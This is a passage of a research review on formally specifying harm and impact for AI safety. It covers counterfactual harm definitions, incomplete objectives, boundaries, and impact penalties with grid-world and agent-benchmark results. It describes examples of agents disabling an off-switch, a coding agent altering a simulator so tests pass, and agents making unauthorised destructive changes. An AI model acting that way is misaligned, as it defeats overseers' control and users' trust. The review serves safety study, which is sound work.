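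Richens and colleagues subtract $\lambda h$ from a system's objective, where $h$ measures harm and $\lambda$ sets how heavily it counts. In a model of doses of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, they found that a lower dose could reduce expected harm by 90% and lose only 2% of the treatment's effect. They also proved that training on outcomes alone cannot provide the same protection in general. Their proof covers any objective that scores only actions, circumstances and actual outcomes, including one learned from human feedback. If the person's welfare depends to some extent on the outcome, some change in how actions lead to outcomes will make the best policy by that objective needlessly harmful. Retraining the system after the change does not help. The theorem shows only that such a change exists, not that it is likely, but a guarantee has to cover unlikely changes too.

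If the default is that Batman keeps his clubs, then keeping them harms nobody, which is the correct result for the omission case. Richens and colleagues handle pre-emption by ignoring some of the routes by which an action affects the outcome. In their version, Alice robs Bob a moment before Eve would have done so. They assess the harm Alice did by comparing the robbery with a world in which she leaves Bob alone and Eve still does nothing. Bob keeps his clubs in that world, so Alice harmed him.

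Beckers and colleagues use a default level of welfare, $d$, instead of a default action. On their definition, an event harms a person if it leaves her below $d$ and if the event, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome rather than a better one. To test for causation, they allow some other facts to stay as they actually were. The cannonball did not kill Batman, because he was already dead. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack caused his death and harmed him. In the golf case, $d$ is Robin's welfare without clubs, and he never falls below it, so he is not harmed.

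### What the designer still has to supply

Neither method determines on its own whether an action was harmful. Richens and colleagues say a user of their formula must provide a causal model of the situation, a measure of the person's welfare, a default and, in some cases, the causal routes that count.

They show why the last item is unavoidable with two stories that have the same causal model. In one, Alice steals a dollar from Bob, which happens to stop Eve from stealing two. In the other, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who is too far away to rescue him, shoots him so that he dies painlessly. Most people would say that Alice harmed Bob in the first story, and many would deny it in the second. Since the model is the same, no formula applied to it alone can give both answers. Beckers and colleagues rightly object that the freedom to choose routes lets a modeller tailor the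 result. Richens and colleagues reply with a case that exposes a real weakness in the rival definition. An officer does not try to save a drowning soldier because a sniper would shoot the soldier either way. They argue that the officer harmed him under the rival definition, because it permits a comparison with a rescue during which no sniper fires.

Whether an action counts as harm can even depend on which options the model includes. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, a driverless car finds a stationary car ahead and steers into the safety fence, injuring its passenger, Bob. Suppose avoiding injury has a value of 1, hitting the fence 0.5 and hitting the other car 0. The manufacturer gave the car two options, to hit the fence or do nothing, and doing nothing would have been worse. On this model the car harmed Bob but did not "strictly" harm him, and the manufacturer can defend its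 choice. Bob says that the car should have alerted him and that he could have swerved to safety. If the model includes that option, and Bob is right about his driving, the car strictly harmed him. The definition shows exactly where Bob and the manufacturer disagree but can't resolve their disagreement.

Defaults also vary from place to place. A waiter who gets no tip is harmed in the United States, where he relies on tips, but arguably not in a European country where nobody expects one. Beckers and colleagues give no general method for choosing a default and regard this flexibility as an advantage. It probably is for a court examining one accident afterwards, but a proof requires a default for every situation the system may face, chosen before the system acts.

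Recent proposals for AI agents use different baselines for measuring harm. *Owner-Harm* (2026) compares the owner's position before and after the agent acts. If an agent sells shares during a crash and saves its owner from a larger loss, the sale may still count as harm because the owner is poorer than before. If the agent doubles the owner's money but gives half the profit to a thief, the theft does not count because the owner is still richer than before. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) instead compares the agent's action with a cautious default action, which a contract must fix in advance. Otherwise an operator could wait to see the charge for an action and then pick whichever default made the harm look smallest.

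A poorly chosen comparison can also produce contradictions. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) describes three tuberculosis treatments where B is less harmful than A and C is less harmful than B, but C is more harmful than A. Such a cycle can arise when harm is measured by the "harm rate" of *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the share of people who do worse under one action than under another. Suppose, for example, that three equally common kinds of patient gain the following years of life.

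| Treatment | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Patient 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Switching from treatment A to treatment B makes only patient 1 worse off, while switching from B to A makes the other two patients worse off, so B looks less harmful than A. By the same reasoning, C looks less harmful than B, and A less harmful than C, so the ranking is circular. Sawant and Stensrud recommend ranking treatments by expected utility, which cannot produce a circular ranking. Comparing every treatment with one fixed default also prevents this, but it makes the choice of default matter even more.

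The causal model is probably the hardest thing to supply. Beckers and colleagues prove that deciding whether harm occurred is intractable in general, but they expect the models people use in practice to have only a few variables. That is reasonable for a case with one car and one fence, but an AGI's actions could affect thousands of people, and a model that small would omit most of them. If the designer uses the AI system's own model instead, as some definitions in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) do, any mistake in that model leads to a mistake in judging who gets hurt.

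Some researchers conclude that nobody can ever complete the specification. Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, treats harm as a random quantity $O$ and the specification as another quantity $I$, and argues that when harm is ambiguous the specification always carries less information than the concept:

$$I(O; I) < H(O).$$

Here $H(O)$ is the uncertainty about harm, and $I(O;I)$ is how much of it the specification removes. Uncertainty alone doesn't imply that $I(O;I) < H(O)$. For example, a fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and a written record of the result removes all of it. The strict inequality depends on the premise that a specification can't fully capture an outside concept, which is the point in dispute.

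An incomplete description of harm can be enough for safety. A rule that a robot arm must stay still whenever anyone is in the room leaves out nearly everything about injury, yet it prevents the arm from hitting people. The rule works because it forbids far more than the harm itself, which also means the robot does less work.

### Strong optimisation of an incomplete list

A list of forbidden actions that is adequate for a weaker system, which rarely finds the gaps, can fail for a stronger one that searches through more plans. Suppose that one plan in a thousand is harmful, breaks no rule on the list and scores better than every safe plan. A system that picks the highest-scoring of ten random plans has about a 1% chance of choosing a harmful plan of this kind. If it picks from ten thousand, it is almost certain to choose one.

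Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a general version of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, people care about $L$ attributes of the world, but the designer's objective includes only $J$ of them, with $J < L$. Their example is a content recommendation service whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The last two are difficult to measure, so the designers ask the system to increase the first two.

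Suppose total value is the sum of the four attributes, and limited attention means their squares can add up to at most 100. Revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being start at 7 each, so the total is 16. As the system raises the first pair equally and lowers the second, the total climbs to 20, where all four attributes equal 5. The designers would be pleased at this point. But the system continues until revenue and engagement reach about 7.1 each and the other two reach zero, which brings the total down to about 14.1, lower than at the start. The loss stops there because no attribute in this example can fall below zero.

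Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss has no limit under certain conditions. People must value every attribute, and the attributes must compete for limited resources, so that more of one eventually means less of another. For any level of value $u$, the possible states worth at least $u$ must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Some omitted attribute must also be able to fall far enough, and the system must optimise its objective as far as it will go. The value of the world then ends up at $u$ or below, however low $u$ is. This holds whichever attributes the objective leaves out, so a better incomplete list does not help.

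A designer who notices the damage will want to add the missing item. In *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry on the AI alignment site Arbital, Yudkowsky explains why this may achieve little. Suppose a plan ranks highest by the system's criterion, and the designer adds a penalty meant to exclude that plan and everything like it. The next-best plan may be the most similar one that does not trigger the penalty. If a factory's most profitable plan is to dump waste in the river and the designer forbids it, the next plan may be to dump it in a stream that feeds the river. Each patch blocks the plan that prompted it, but the designer has to find and exclude every harmful plan that ranks above the best safe one, and a more capable system can find more of them.

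Both arguments concern a fixed objective that a system maximises without limit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that two changes help. If the system holds every unmentioned attribute at its starting value, any gain in its objective is a real gain. It would have to do this even for attributes that nobody has listed, which is what impact measures attempt. Alternatively, people can update the objective at regular intervals. In the worst case this does not help, because the system might do severe damage before the first update, so the safest choice is to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that people can secure steady improvements if the system changes the world slowly enough and never wastes resources, but both conditions would themselves need a guarantee.

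### Protecting boundaries

Another proposal is to protect the boundaries of people and groups instead of listing harms. *«Boundaries», Part 1* (Critch, 2022) argues that utility theory lacks a concept of the boundary between a living system and its surroundings, such as a cell's membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard or a national border. Murder, burglary and invasion are very different physical events, but each crosses a boundary without permission. *Respect for Boundaries as non-arbitrary coordination norms* develops Critch's suggestion that many kinds of agent should, to some extent, arrive at norms of respecting boundaries. If so, a rule about boundaries would depend less on the values of whoever wrote it.

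David Dalrymple, one of the main proponents of guaranteed safe AI, saw boundaries as a promising basis for a safety specification. He hoped for a property that everyone's considered values would support and that would be strong enough to prevent a system from killing everyone, though it could leave out most of ethics.

To use boundaries in a proof, someone has to define them mathematically, and Critch has proposed doing this with Markov blankets. Let $V$ stand for the inside of a system, $E$ for its environment and $B$ for the boundary between them. $B$ is a Markov blanket if, once you know the state of $B$, learning about $E$ tells you nothing more about $V$:

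$$P(V \mid B, E) = P(V \mid B).$$

All influence between inside and outside then passes through the boundary $B$. Sound reaches the brain through the ears, which are part of the boundary. A bullet breaks the boundary, after which the outside affects the organs directly. A designer could measure how much influence gets in without passing through $B$ and require the system to keep it near zero.

Abram Demski objected that the boundary of an agent is not a fixed set of variables. In a causal diagram, a blanket consists of particular variables, such as the contents of certain places at certain times. But people move, and where they go depends on other events, so the variables that describe a woman's skin if she turns left describe empty air if she turns right. Demski acknowledged that blankets defined without a causal diagram might avoid this problem. A designer could also use variables that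 move with the person, such as the state of her left lung, but the verifier would then have to identify the person before it could draw her boundary. It is even less clear which variables are inside an organisation or a nation.

Even if someone solves this, a blanket would be poor at separating harmful influences from harmless ones, because it tracks only the route an influence takes. A warning, a lie and a campaign of manipulation all arrive through the eyes and ears, so none of them bypasses the boundary. This is a large gap for a system that acts mainly by producing text. A rule strict enough to block every influence on a person's beliefs would prevent the system from answering questions.

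Consent creates the opposite problem, because it can make crossing a boundary acceptable. A surgeon cuts through a patient's skin, but whether this violates her depends on whether she agreed, what the surgeon told her and whether she was free to refuse. A specification would have to define these conditions, and manipulation can produce an agreement that looks genuine. In trade, too, when a shop sells a bicycle, the bicycle crosses from one owner's boundary to another's, and only the agreement distinguishes the sale from a theft.

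Some harms cross no boundary. A new shop can ruin the one next door without touching it, which most people accept as competition. A machine that removed the oxygen from the air would kill everyone nearby without breaking anyone's skin. The designer could close this gap by including the air that people need, but would then be listing the things people depend on, and that list could again be incomplete. Boundaries still help show which protections matter most, and they are most precise where law and engineering have already defined them, as with a computer account or a locked room.

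### Ruling out only catastrophes

Those who hope for guarantees can reply that a specification doesn't have to settle all of this. People disagree about tips and euthanasia, but almost nobody disputes that human extinction would be a disaster. A proof that a system will not cause a catastrophe would be worth having even if it ignored every smaller harm. Dalrymple has compared this to making sure that music doesn't damage someone's hearing, which you can do by keeping the volume below 80 decibels, even if you understand nothing about music.

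The reply does remove much of the disagreement over defaults and welfare, since a catastrophe is bad by any plausible comparison. Whether it also makes the specification short is less clear. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that it does not. They study a highly capable system that maximises a fixed objective defined over outcomes, and they ask how much information about people's real preferences the objective must contain merely to avoid catastrophe. Simplified, their bound is

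$$\text{bits needed} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\; D(v \,\|\, \varepsilon).$$

Here $p$ is the highest chance, across all outcomes, that a capable system could bring about a given outcome. A result counts as catastrophic if its value is below $v$, and $\varepsilon$, which is close to zero, reflects the value people get when a system optimises an arbitrary goal. $D$ is a standard measure of how different two probabilities are. The factor $1/p$ appears because any particular safe outcome may be impossible, so the designer has to specify many alternatives.

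The bound depends heavily on these numbers. With $p$ at one in a million, $v = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it is about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes, far less than a company uses to train a model. Marklund and colleagues reach a prohibitive figure for a coding agent by assuming that specifying each outcome takes terabytes. Describing an outcome in full may well take that much, but their bound depends on the information needed to pick out a safe one, which is large only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare.

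The theorem also assumes that the values of outcomes are independent of one another, so learning that one outcome is safe gives no information about similar ones. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and extend the result to groups of outcomes with the same value, but the values of different groups are still independent. A proposal to rule out only catastrophes relies on a simple property, such as "people are still alive", that covers vast numbers of outcomes. The theorem's assumptions exclude such properties, so it cannot show that they are insufficient.

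Their example of a power grid is more convincing. A company tells a coding agent to reduce outages while keeping the software's simulated tests passing. Most outages occur when sensors trigger a protective shutdown, so the agent makes the triggers less sensitive, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. Outages become rarer, but a catastrophic blackout becomes more likely. Everyone involved agrees that such a blackout would be terrible, but they had no rule that excluded the steps leading to it. Marklund and colleagues note that designers can patch any failure like this once they have found it, but there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

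A specification against catastrophe therefore has to apply well before the catastrophe happens. The braking car's rule takes effect 50 metres from the obstacle, because on contact it would be too late. A rule against hearing damage from music can limit loudness, since any sound that damages hearing has to be loud and a cheap meter can measure that. Some catastrophes also depend on an earlier step that can be controlled. Someone who wants to use a dangerous virus has to physically make it, and laboratories can control the equipment and materials. Young proposes physical limits on a machine's speed, force and reach that hold whatever its software does. Such limits can give very strong protection against the dangers they cover.

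Nobody has identified a quantity that could serve the same purpose as loudness for catastrophes in general. A system might contribute to a catastrophe through a weapon, a financial collapse, a gradual loss of political control or some route that nobody has thought of, and each step might look like ordinary work. A system could satisfy the condition "at least eight billion people are alive" while imprisoning all of them, or while following a plan that starts killing people only after the period that the verifier examines. Restricting the specification to catastrophes makes it much easier to agree on what to prevent, but designers must still find conditions that every route to a catastrophe would violate early enough for someone to stop it.

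## Limiting the total effect instead of listing harms

An agent that changes very little about the world cannot cause a catastrophe by any route, including routes nobody has thought of. This is the appeal of limiting how much a system changes instead of listing what it must not change. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) develop this idea for very powerful systems in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*. They point out that such a system, if told to filter spam, could satisfy the instruction by shutting down the internet. They would therefore require the world to stay almost as it would have been without the system. The system would then filter a few more messages and do little else, even if its designer wrote the goal carelessly.

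### Task reward minus a penalty for impact

Armstrong and Levinstein's system maximises

$$U = u - \mu R.$$

Here $u$ is the system's success at the task, $R$ is an impact measure, a number for how much the system has changed the world compared with a baseline, and $\mu$ is the weight given to impact. They cap $u$ but not $R$, so that success at the task can never outweigh unlimited impact.

Their baseline is the world in which the system never turned on. To make that world possible, they imagine the start signal passing through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. $R$ then compares what would probably happen if the signal got through ($X$) and if it did not ($\neg X$).

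Someone still has to decide what counts as a change, since every action rearranges atoms. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest describing the world by millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Nobody needs to care about these quantities or measure them. The hope is that no system could take over the planet without disturbing some of them. If $V$ is a complete set of values for all the quantities, one version of the measure is

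$$R = \max_V \big| P(V \mid X) - P(V \mid \neg X) \big|,$$

the largest shift in the probability of any one set of values.

As written, this formula can miss enormous changes. Suppose that a thousand outcomes are equally likely without the system, and a different thousand are equally likely with it. Each probability shifts by only 1 in 1,000, even though the two sets of outcomes don't overlap. Adding up the shifts would solve this, and Armstrong and Levinstein say that "softer" versions of the maximum could work. They also propose measuring how much data about the distant future an ideal observer would need to work out whether the system had ever been switched on. These proposals were all theoretical, and experiments began with measures that a small learning program could compute.

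### Counting the states an agent can still reach

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give an agent the reward

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}).$$

At time $t$ the world is in state $s_t$ and the agent takes action $a_t$, which earns the task reward $r$. The next state is $s_{t+1}$, and the baseline state at that time is $s'_{t+1}$. The distance $d$ measures how far apart these two states are, and $\beta$ is the weight.

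A simple choice for $d$ is the difficulty of getting from the actual state back to the baseline state. But this reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues therefore introduced relative reachability, which averages over every state the world could be in:

$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\big(\text{reach}(s'_t, s) - \text{reach}(s_t, s),\; 0\big).$$

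$S$ is the set of all states, and $|S|$ is the number of states. $\text{reach}(x, y)$ measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how easily the agent can get from state $x$ to state $y$. It equals $\gamma^N$ if the quickest route takes $N$ steps, where $\gamma$ is a discount factor of at most 1. With $\gamma = 1$, the time taken does not matter, and $\text{reach}(x, y)$ is the agent's highest achievable probability of ever getting from $x$ to $y$. Taking the maximum with zero means that only losses in reachability count.

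Suppose that a robot can be in either of two rooms and a vase can be whole or broken, which makes four states. While the vase is whole, the robot can reach all four. Once the vase is broken, it can reach only two. With $\gamma = 1$, the penalty for breaking the vase is

$$d_{RR} = \frac{0 + 0 + 1 + 1}{4} = 0.5.$$

If a shortcut through the vase earns 1 and a detour around it earns 0.8, the robot takes the detour when $0.8 > 1 - 0.5\beta$, that is, when $\beta > 0.4$.

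That weight stops working when there are more vases. Suppose there are two, each on its own shortcut, and the designer has chosen $\beta = 0.5$ to be safe. There are now eight states. Breaking one vase leaves four reachable, and breaking both leaves two.

| Vases broken | Task reward | Relative reachability penalty | Reward minus 0.5 × penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 |
| One | 1.8 | 0.5 | 1.55 |
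| Both | 2.0 | 0.75 | 1.625 |

The robot breaks both vases, although the same penalty weight would have protected a single vase. Each further broken vase adds half as much to the penalty as the one before, and the penalty never exceeds 1, however much the robot destroys. With ten vases and ten shortcuts, the designer would need a weight of about 2 to protect them all.

Krakovna and colleagues want a large reward to be able to outweigh the penalty, because a strict rule against irreversible changes would stop an agent from breaking eggs to make an omelette. This flexibility also means that the penalty discourages harm without ruling it out.

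### Counting the goals an agent could still achieve

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent some auxiliary reward functions besides its task. These can be random, and they need not include anything that people want. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the most reward the agent could expect to collect for auxiliary goal $i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, with later rewards discounted, and let $\varnothing$ stand for doing nothing. The agent then maximises

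$$r(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)},$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight. The denominator makes the penalty a share of what the agent could achieve by waiting.

Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, and after doing nothing the agent could collect 4 for one and 6 for the other. An action that reduces the 6 to 3 has a penalty of $3/(4+6) = 0.3$, and an action that raises it to 9 has the same penalty. Gains are penalized to discourage the agent from avoiding shutdown. A switched-off agent can achieve nothing, so escaping the off-switch improves its prospects for almost every goal. Relative reachability counts only losses, so it would not penalize the escape.

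Turner and colleagues argue that breaking a factory's equipment, for example, interferes with many goals, probably including the one the designers failed to write down. If so, an agent that stays able to pursue random goals also tends to stay able to pursue the right one. This claim depends on how goals happen to be related in a given environment, and the researchers tested it by experiment.

### Choosing the baseline

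Both measures need a baseline, and the choice affects behaviour as much as the choice of default affected the definitions of harm.

If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to stop other people from changing anything. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, a customer at the end of a restaurant's conveyor belt is about to eat a dish of sushi. Eating it is irreversible, so the agent can avoid a penalty by taking the sushi off the belt.

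If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent never acted, the agent has no reason to keep the sushi from the customer, who would have eaten it anyway. But this inaction baseline can lead an agent to undo its own useful results, which researchers call offsetting. Suppose the agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase breaks in the baseline, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. The agent can collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to remove that deviation.

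Turner and colleagues proposed a stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action only with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is penalized once for each change and gains nothing by reversing it. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts this baseline for the same reason. However, the baseline can miss delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt that will later break it, the vase is still intact right after the action, and by the time it breaks, it would break even if the agent did nothing. To catch such effects, the designer has to simulate two futures, one after the action and one after doing nothing, with the agent inactive from then on in both.

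That simulation creates new problems, because doing nothing is not always safe. On a winding road, a driverless car that does nothing crashes. Krakovna and colleagues note that a car compared with that simulated crash would get no penalty for spilling coffee on its seats, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) gives a worse case, in which a driver concludes that letting go of the wheel is the least disruptive action. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) adds that an agent considering a jump cannot take its landing into account if the simulation freezes it in mid-air.

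Some offsetting is also desirable. Lindner and colleagues retell an example in which a robot opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the robot closes the door behind it. Under the stepwise baseline, the robot is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't reduce the penalty. They conclude that designers need a new baseline that would let an agent clean up after itself without undoing what it was supposed to achieve. For tasks with a clear goal, they suggest using a causal diagram to identify the effects of reaching the goal and forbidding the agent to reverse them. They had no equivalent method for tasks without a clear end.

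### Experiments from 2018 to 2020

Krakovna and colleagues tested their penalties in grid worlds, tiny simulated rooms in which an agent moves one square at a time. They trained the agent over 10,000 attempts and averaged the results over 20 runs. A score of 1 meant the agent behaved as intended, and a score of 0 meant it did the harmful thing.

In the restaurant, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. Relative reachability with the starting-state baseline lowered this to 0, because the agent removed the sushi, while the other two baselines gave nearly perfect scores. In the vase world, discounted relative reachability scored 0 with the inaction baseline and did well with the stepwise one. In a third world, an agent could either push a box into a corner, where nobody could recover it, or take a slightly longer path. The simple measure of irreversibility scored 0 there, and relative reachability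 scored close to 1.

These results depended on a weight that a designer might not be able to find. For each penalty and each world, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one with the best score. The score included the harm they had hidden from the agent. The experiments therefore show that a good weight existed in each world, but not that a designer could find it without already knowing what the harm was.

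Turner and colleagues used five grid worlds, each with one side effect to avoid. Their agents planned nine steps ahead using a perfect model of the world.

| Method | Pushing a crate into a corner | Bumping into a person | Disabling the off-switch | Putting a rescued vase back on the belt | Blocking a pallet meant for a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fails | Fails | Fails | Avoids | Avoids |
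| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Avoids | Avoids | Fails | Fails | Avoids |
| Attainable utility, starting-state baseline | Avoids | Avoids | Fails | Avoids | Fails |
| Attainable utility, inaction baseline | Avoids | Avoids | Avoids | Fails | Avoids |
| Attainable utility, stepwise baseline | Avoids | Avoids | Avoids | Avoids | Avoids |
| The same, learned without a model of the world | Avoids | Avoids | Fails | Avoids | Avoids |

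The method normally used 30 random auxiliary goals, but five were enough. The last row is a reason for caution, because disabling the switch has a delayed effect and an agent without a model could not look far enough ahead to count it.

Wainwright and Eckersley's SafeLife is a much harder test. Its grid follows the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, in which a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes to life, and a live cell with fewer than two or more than three dies. A small disturbance can therefore spread across the board. The agent earns points for building patterns in marked places or removing red cells, but nothing for sparing the fragile green patterns nearby. To score side effects, the evaluators compare where green cells end up with where they would have been had the agent done nothing, averaging each over 1,000 states because chance and chaos affect both.

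In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) applied attainable utility preservation to SafeLife with a single auxiliary goal, derived from a small network that compressed the agent's view into one number. They compared it with PPO, a standard learning method, trained on the task reward alone. On the most chaotic task, their agent earned 111% of PPO's reward with 39% of its side effects. It caused 28% of PPO's side effects on an easier building task, but 63% on a more crowded version, where it also earned less reward than PPO, and about three-quarters on a task of removing red cells. An agent trained with a cruder penalty, for any cell that differed from its starting state, did better on those last two tasks but usually earned nothing on the chaotic one. When Turner and colleagues raised the weight on their own penalty far enough, their agent stopped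 moving.

Cutting damage this much with one arbitrary goal is impressive, because the world has billions of states and nobody told the agent about green cells. But most tests used the levels the agents had trained on, and every penalised agent still caused some damage.

### Tests on language-model agents

Few researchers have tested an impact penalty on agents built from language models. The closest test is by Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. Their main agent gives each possible action a score $U(s,a)$. Several weaker models, the overseers, also score it, and the penalty is

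$$\Delta(s,a) = \sum_i |q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0)|,$$

where $q_i$ is the score from overseer $i$ and $a_0$ is a cautious default action. The agent takes the action with the highest $U - \lambda\Delta$. This is attainable utility preservation with the opinions of overseers in place of auxiliary goals.

The weight $\lambda$ changes as the agent works. After each step,

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha),$$

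where $\ell_t$ is the harm observed, from 0 to 1, $\alpha$ is the rate of harm that the user will tolerate, and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.1$, a violation raises the weight by 0.09 and a clean step lowers it by 0.01. One violation for every nine clean steps therefore keeps the weight steady, and that is the tolerated rate of 10%.

Overman and Bayati prove that the average harm over the first $n$ steps is at most

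$$\alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{n},$$

where $\lambda_0$ is the starting weight and $\bar\lambda$ is a weight high enough to make the agent always choose the default. The bound holds for any sequence of situations, even one that an adversary picks. It assumes that the default is harmless and that someone observes the harm after every step. If $\bar\lambda$ is 1, $\lambda_0$ is 0 and $\eta$ is 0.1, the extra term is 11 percentage points after 100 steps and about 0.1 after 10,000.

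They tried the method on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games in which people have labelled 13 kinds of ethical violation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, with five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as overseers. These are the results for one game, over ten runs of 100 steps.

| Setting | Violation rate | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
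| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the default action | 0% | 35.0 |

The violation rate also stayed close to the target in a test with a coding agent.

This is a theorem about a penalty on a modern agent, but the method still requires a list of harms. The 13 categories determined both what counted as a violation and which action was the default. The method also raises the penalty's weight only after something has gone wrong. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that it is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes, where there may be no chance to adjust after the first violation.

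Most other recent work measures side effects without penalising them. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly considered the side effects of language-model agents at the evaluation stage. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports results for 11 models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2% of runs, the models made changes that the user had not authorised. For example, an agent might cancel a whole series of meetings when asked to cancel one. The rate of unauthorised changes was 38.8% when the request was ambiguous and the agent should have asked a question, and 8.4% otherwise.

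*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that leading coding agents completed 95% of 150 tasks, but only 37% without causing a particular harm. In one task, the user wanted a script that appended one file to another and could run repeatedly without adding the same text again. The agent did this by emptying the second file. Chen and colleagues selected tasks on which weaker agents had already caused harm, so the 37% is not an estimate for everyday work. The result shows that stronger agents still cause harm on many of these tasks.

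In these tests, people or programs had to specify the permitted changes or the harm for each task. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) compares the final state of a business database with a correct version, which reveals duplicate records and changes to unrelated objects. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) uses a language model to judge whether a coding agent changed its environment more than the task required. *POLAR* (2026) comes closer to a general measure by scoring how reversible an agent's tool calls are. A call with an exact inverse can get full credit, one that can only be compensated for imperfectly gets less, and one with an effect outside the system gets none. An email to a customer would presumably get no credit, whatever it contains.

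### No natural unit for impact

To turn any of these measures into a safety requirement, someone has to choose a weight or an upper limit. The braking car's limit was a distance in metres, and zero meant a collision, but a relative reachability of 0.3 doesn't correspond to any similarly clear outcome.

Designers might start with a very high weight, at which the system does nothing, and lower it until the system becomes useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the system might do nothing through a million small reductions and then do something harmful at the next one, because there may be no setting at which it is both safe and useful. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, add that people watching the system may not notice when they have lowered the weight too far, since the system may foresee long-term effects that they do not.

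If a penalty measures the wrong thing, changing its weight cannot fix it. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant whose controller is penalized for the mass of its waste. The controller may choose a reaction that produces a little poison over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. The plant shuts down if the penalty's weight is high, and may release the poison if it is low. Naiff and Goel retell a larger-scale example, in which a system predicts that its actions will slightly shift the orbits of the planets over a billion years. Measured by the mass displaced, killing everyone on Earth would be trivial by comparison.

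Both examples suggest that a useful impact measure has to reflect what people care about, which impact measures were meant to avoid. Naiff and Goel accept this but argue that impact is still easier to specify than value. People with different values may still agree on which actions have a large impact. In their example, Gandhi and Hitler would agree that invading Poland does. When people disagree, a designer can count an action as high-impact if anyone thinks it is. The measure also needs to be accurate only for small changes, as long as it recognises large ones as large, and overestimating impact only reduces performance. This is probably the best reason to prefer an impact limit to a full account of human values. But designers would still have to define the limit, and if they count an action as high-impact whenever anyone thinks it is, the system may be allowed to do very little.

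### Small effects that spread or add up

In a chaotic world, even the smallest action eventually changes almost everything. Naiff and Goel note that lifting a finger can alter the weather, which can delay a conception by seconds, so that a different person is born. A strict comparison of outcomes therefore assigns an enormous impact to every action and every alternative to it.

Armstrong and Levinstein reply that a system should compare probabilities instead of particular outcomes. Suppose an AI gives an unpredictable voter apricots for breakfast instead of biscuits, and this happens to swing a very close election. Nobody could have predicted the result from the breakfast, so the probability of each result is almost the same with either breakfast, and the impact counts as low. Lindner and colleagues also recommended this approach, but in 2021 they knew of no impact penalty that used it. The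 scoring in SafeLife shows that the approach can work on a small board.

The reply works less well as the system gets better at prediction. If the system can predict how the voter will respond to apricots, choosing breakfast becomes a high-impact decision. Lindner and colleagues expect highly capable agents to have a stronger incentive to do nothing for this reason. The designer could lower the weight to get them to act, but that might no longer deter serious harm.

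Small effects can also add up across many systems. Suppose each copy of an assistant is allowed to raise the probability of a financial crash by no more than one in a million. A million copies that all recommend the same investment could together make a crash almost certain, even though each copy stays within its limit. A single agent's effects can also add up over time if the limit applies to each action separately under the stepwise baseline.

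Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making each system indifferent to whether the others exist, but they call this a patch and warn that repeated patching ends when people run out of objections rather than when the system is safe. Indifference would stop the systems from coordinating, but the effects of identical copies could still add up by accident. A designer could instead divide one limit among all the copies, but would need to know how many there will be, which is difficult once anyone can download the model.

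### Useful work that changes a great deal

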